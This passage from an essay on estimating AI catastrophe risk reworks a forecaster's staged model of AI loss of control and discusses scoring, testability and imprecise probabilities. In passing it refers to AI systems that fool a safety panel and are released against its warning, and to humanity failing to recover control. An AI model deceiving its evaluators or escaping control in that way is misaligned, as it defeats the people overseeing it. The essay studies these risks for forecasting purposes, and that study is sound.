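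The two answers can't both be right. If the damage has a 45% chance and both stages together have a 42% chance, then 93% of the futures with damage must include a release against the panel's warning, but she had said 60%. Starting from the damage had made her think of systems that fooled the panel or came from small developers, which she had barely considered when she started from stage 3.

She lowers the probability of stage 4 given stage 3 to 60%, which gives the two stages together a 36% chance. She also raises the overall chance of the damage to 48%, and the chance that stage 3 came first if the damage occurs to 75%, which again gives 36%. That leaves a 12% chance of the damage without stage 3. If loss of control follows in 60% of those cases too, they contribute 7.2%, so she raises her figure for other routes from 3% to 7.2%.

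Her total for fast progress is now 21.6% + 7.2% = 28.8%. Her overall total has hardly changed, at 10.7%, but a quarter of the risk under fast progress now comes from futures without a release against the panel's warning. So a law forcing developers to obey the panel would reduce the risk less than her first version implied.

Before seeing the stages, she wrote down a direct estimate of 20%. Her colleague asks her to split it by scenario, and she gives 40% for fast progress and 12% for slow progress. About two-thirds of the gap between her direct and staged estimates comes from slow progress. To get 12% for slow progress from the stages, she would have to raise stage 5 from 10% to 55%. If she can't explain why people would so often fail to recover after years to prepare, she should lower her direct estimate.

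### Which weights can be tested

Forecasters can make early stages testable by breaking them into many questions with near deadlines, such as whether AI-assisted ransomware will cause a certain amount of damage next year. A common way to score each answer is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. Suppose 14 of 20 events happen. A forecaster who gave each a 70% chance gets an average score of 0.21, while one who gave each 95% gets a worse score of 0.27 for being overconfident.

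Parts of a model can be tested too. Researchers run experiments in which novices attempt a hacking task with or without an AI model's help, and Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such experiments are run. One of their models predicts a rise in certain ransomware attacks once AI can solve every task in a particular test. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. But AI capabilities and attack statistics are changing at the same time, so it will be hard to show that one change caused the other.

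The later weights are much harder to test, because a conditional forecast gets a score only if its condition comes true. Carlsmith's 2021 weights imply about an 86% chance that at least one of the first four stages fails, in which case nobody will ever find out whether 40% was a good number for stage 5. If all four come true, there will be one outcome to score, and if that outcome is permanent disempowerment, the score will come too late to help anyone. Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem, that only real outcomes could validate these models, but the models exist to help people avoid those outcomes.

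As a partial substitute, they suggest internal checks, such as varying each input to see how much the total changes. These checks can show that a model is fragile, but not that it is right.

### Refusing to give a single number

Some people conclude that nobody should give an exact probability for something like stage 5. If the evidence can't distinguish 10% from 40%, choosing 25% suggests knowledge that nobody has. The theory of imprecise probabilities lets a person hold a set of probabilities without weighting them. This goes further than reporting a range around an average, because without weights there is no average. The IPCC's sea-level boxes are loosely similar.

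Suppose the forecaster will say only that her credence in fast progress is between 10% and 60%. Her probability of losing control is 28.8% given fast progress and 3% given slow progress, so her overall probability lies between about 6% and 18%. She would pay up to 6 cents for a ticket worth $1 if control is lost, sell one for 18 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between. The argument that incoherent credences lead to certain losses assumed that people buy and sell at the same price, which she doesn't do. Her bets can't guarantee her a loss, because someone with a single credence of 10% in fast progress would accept all of them too.

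Risk analysts seldom work this way. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) consider the theory useful when knowledge is very limited, but they leave it out of their main classification because it only partly fits the methods commonly used in practice. Murray and colleagues note that it represents ranges of belief well but can be demanding to compute.

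The range also needs exact endpoints, and 10% and 60% may be no easier to defend than 30%. Evidence that is three times as likely if progress is fast would move her range from 10%–60% to 25%–82%. Widening the range to 0%–100% wouldn't solve the problem, because she could then never learn anything from such evidence.

She may still have to act. Take the earlier case of a catastrophe that would cost 100 units and a precaution that would certainly prevent it. If the precaution costs 3, it is worth taking at every probability between 6% and 18%, and if it costs 25, it is worth taking at none of them, so she doesn't need a single number in either case. But if it costs 10, it is worth taking only when the risk is above 10%, and her range includes probabilities both above and below that. She then needs some other way to decide, because doing nothing is also a choice.

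She could prepare for the worst probability in her range and take the precaution, which in this decision is the same as acting on a credence of 18%. Critics of imprecise probabilities say that she has then given the possibilities weights after all, without having to defend them. She can reply that she was following a cautious rule and that her choice doesn't reveal what she believes. That seems fair for a single decision. A government dividing its budget between AI, pandemics and nuclear war would find it harder to rely on this rule, because it would spend most on whichever danger had the widest range.
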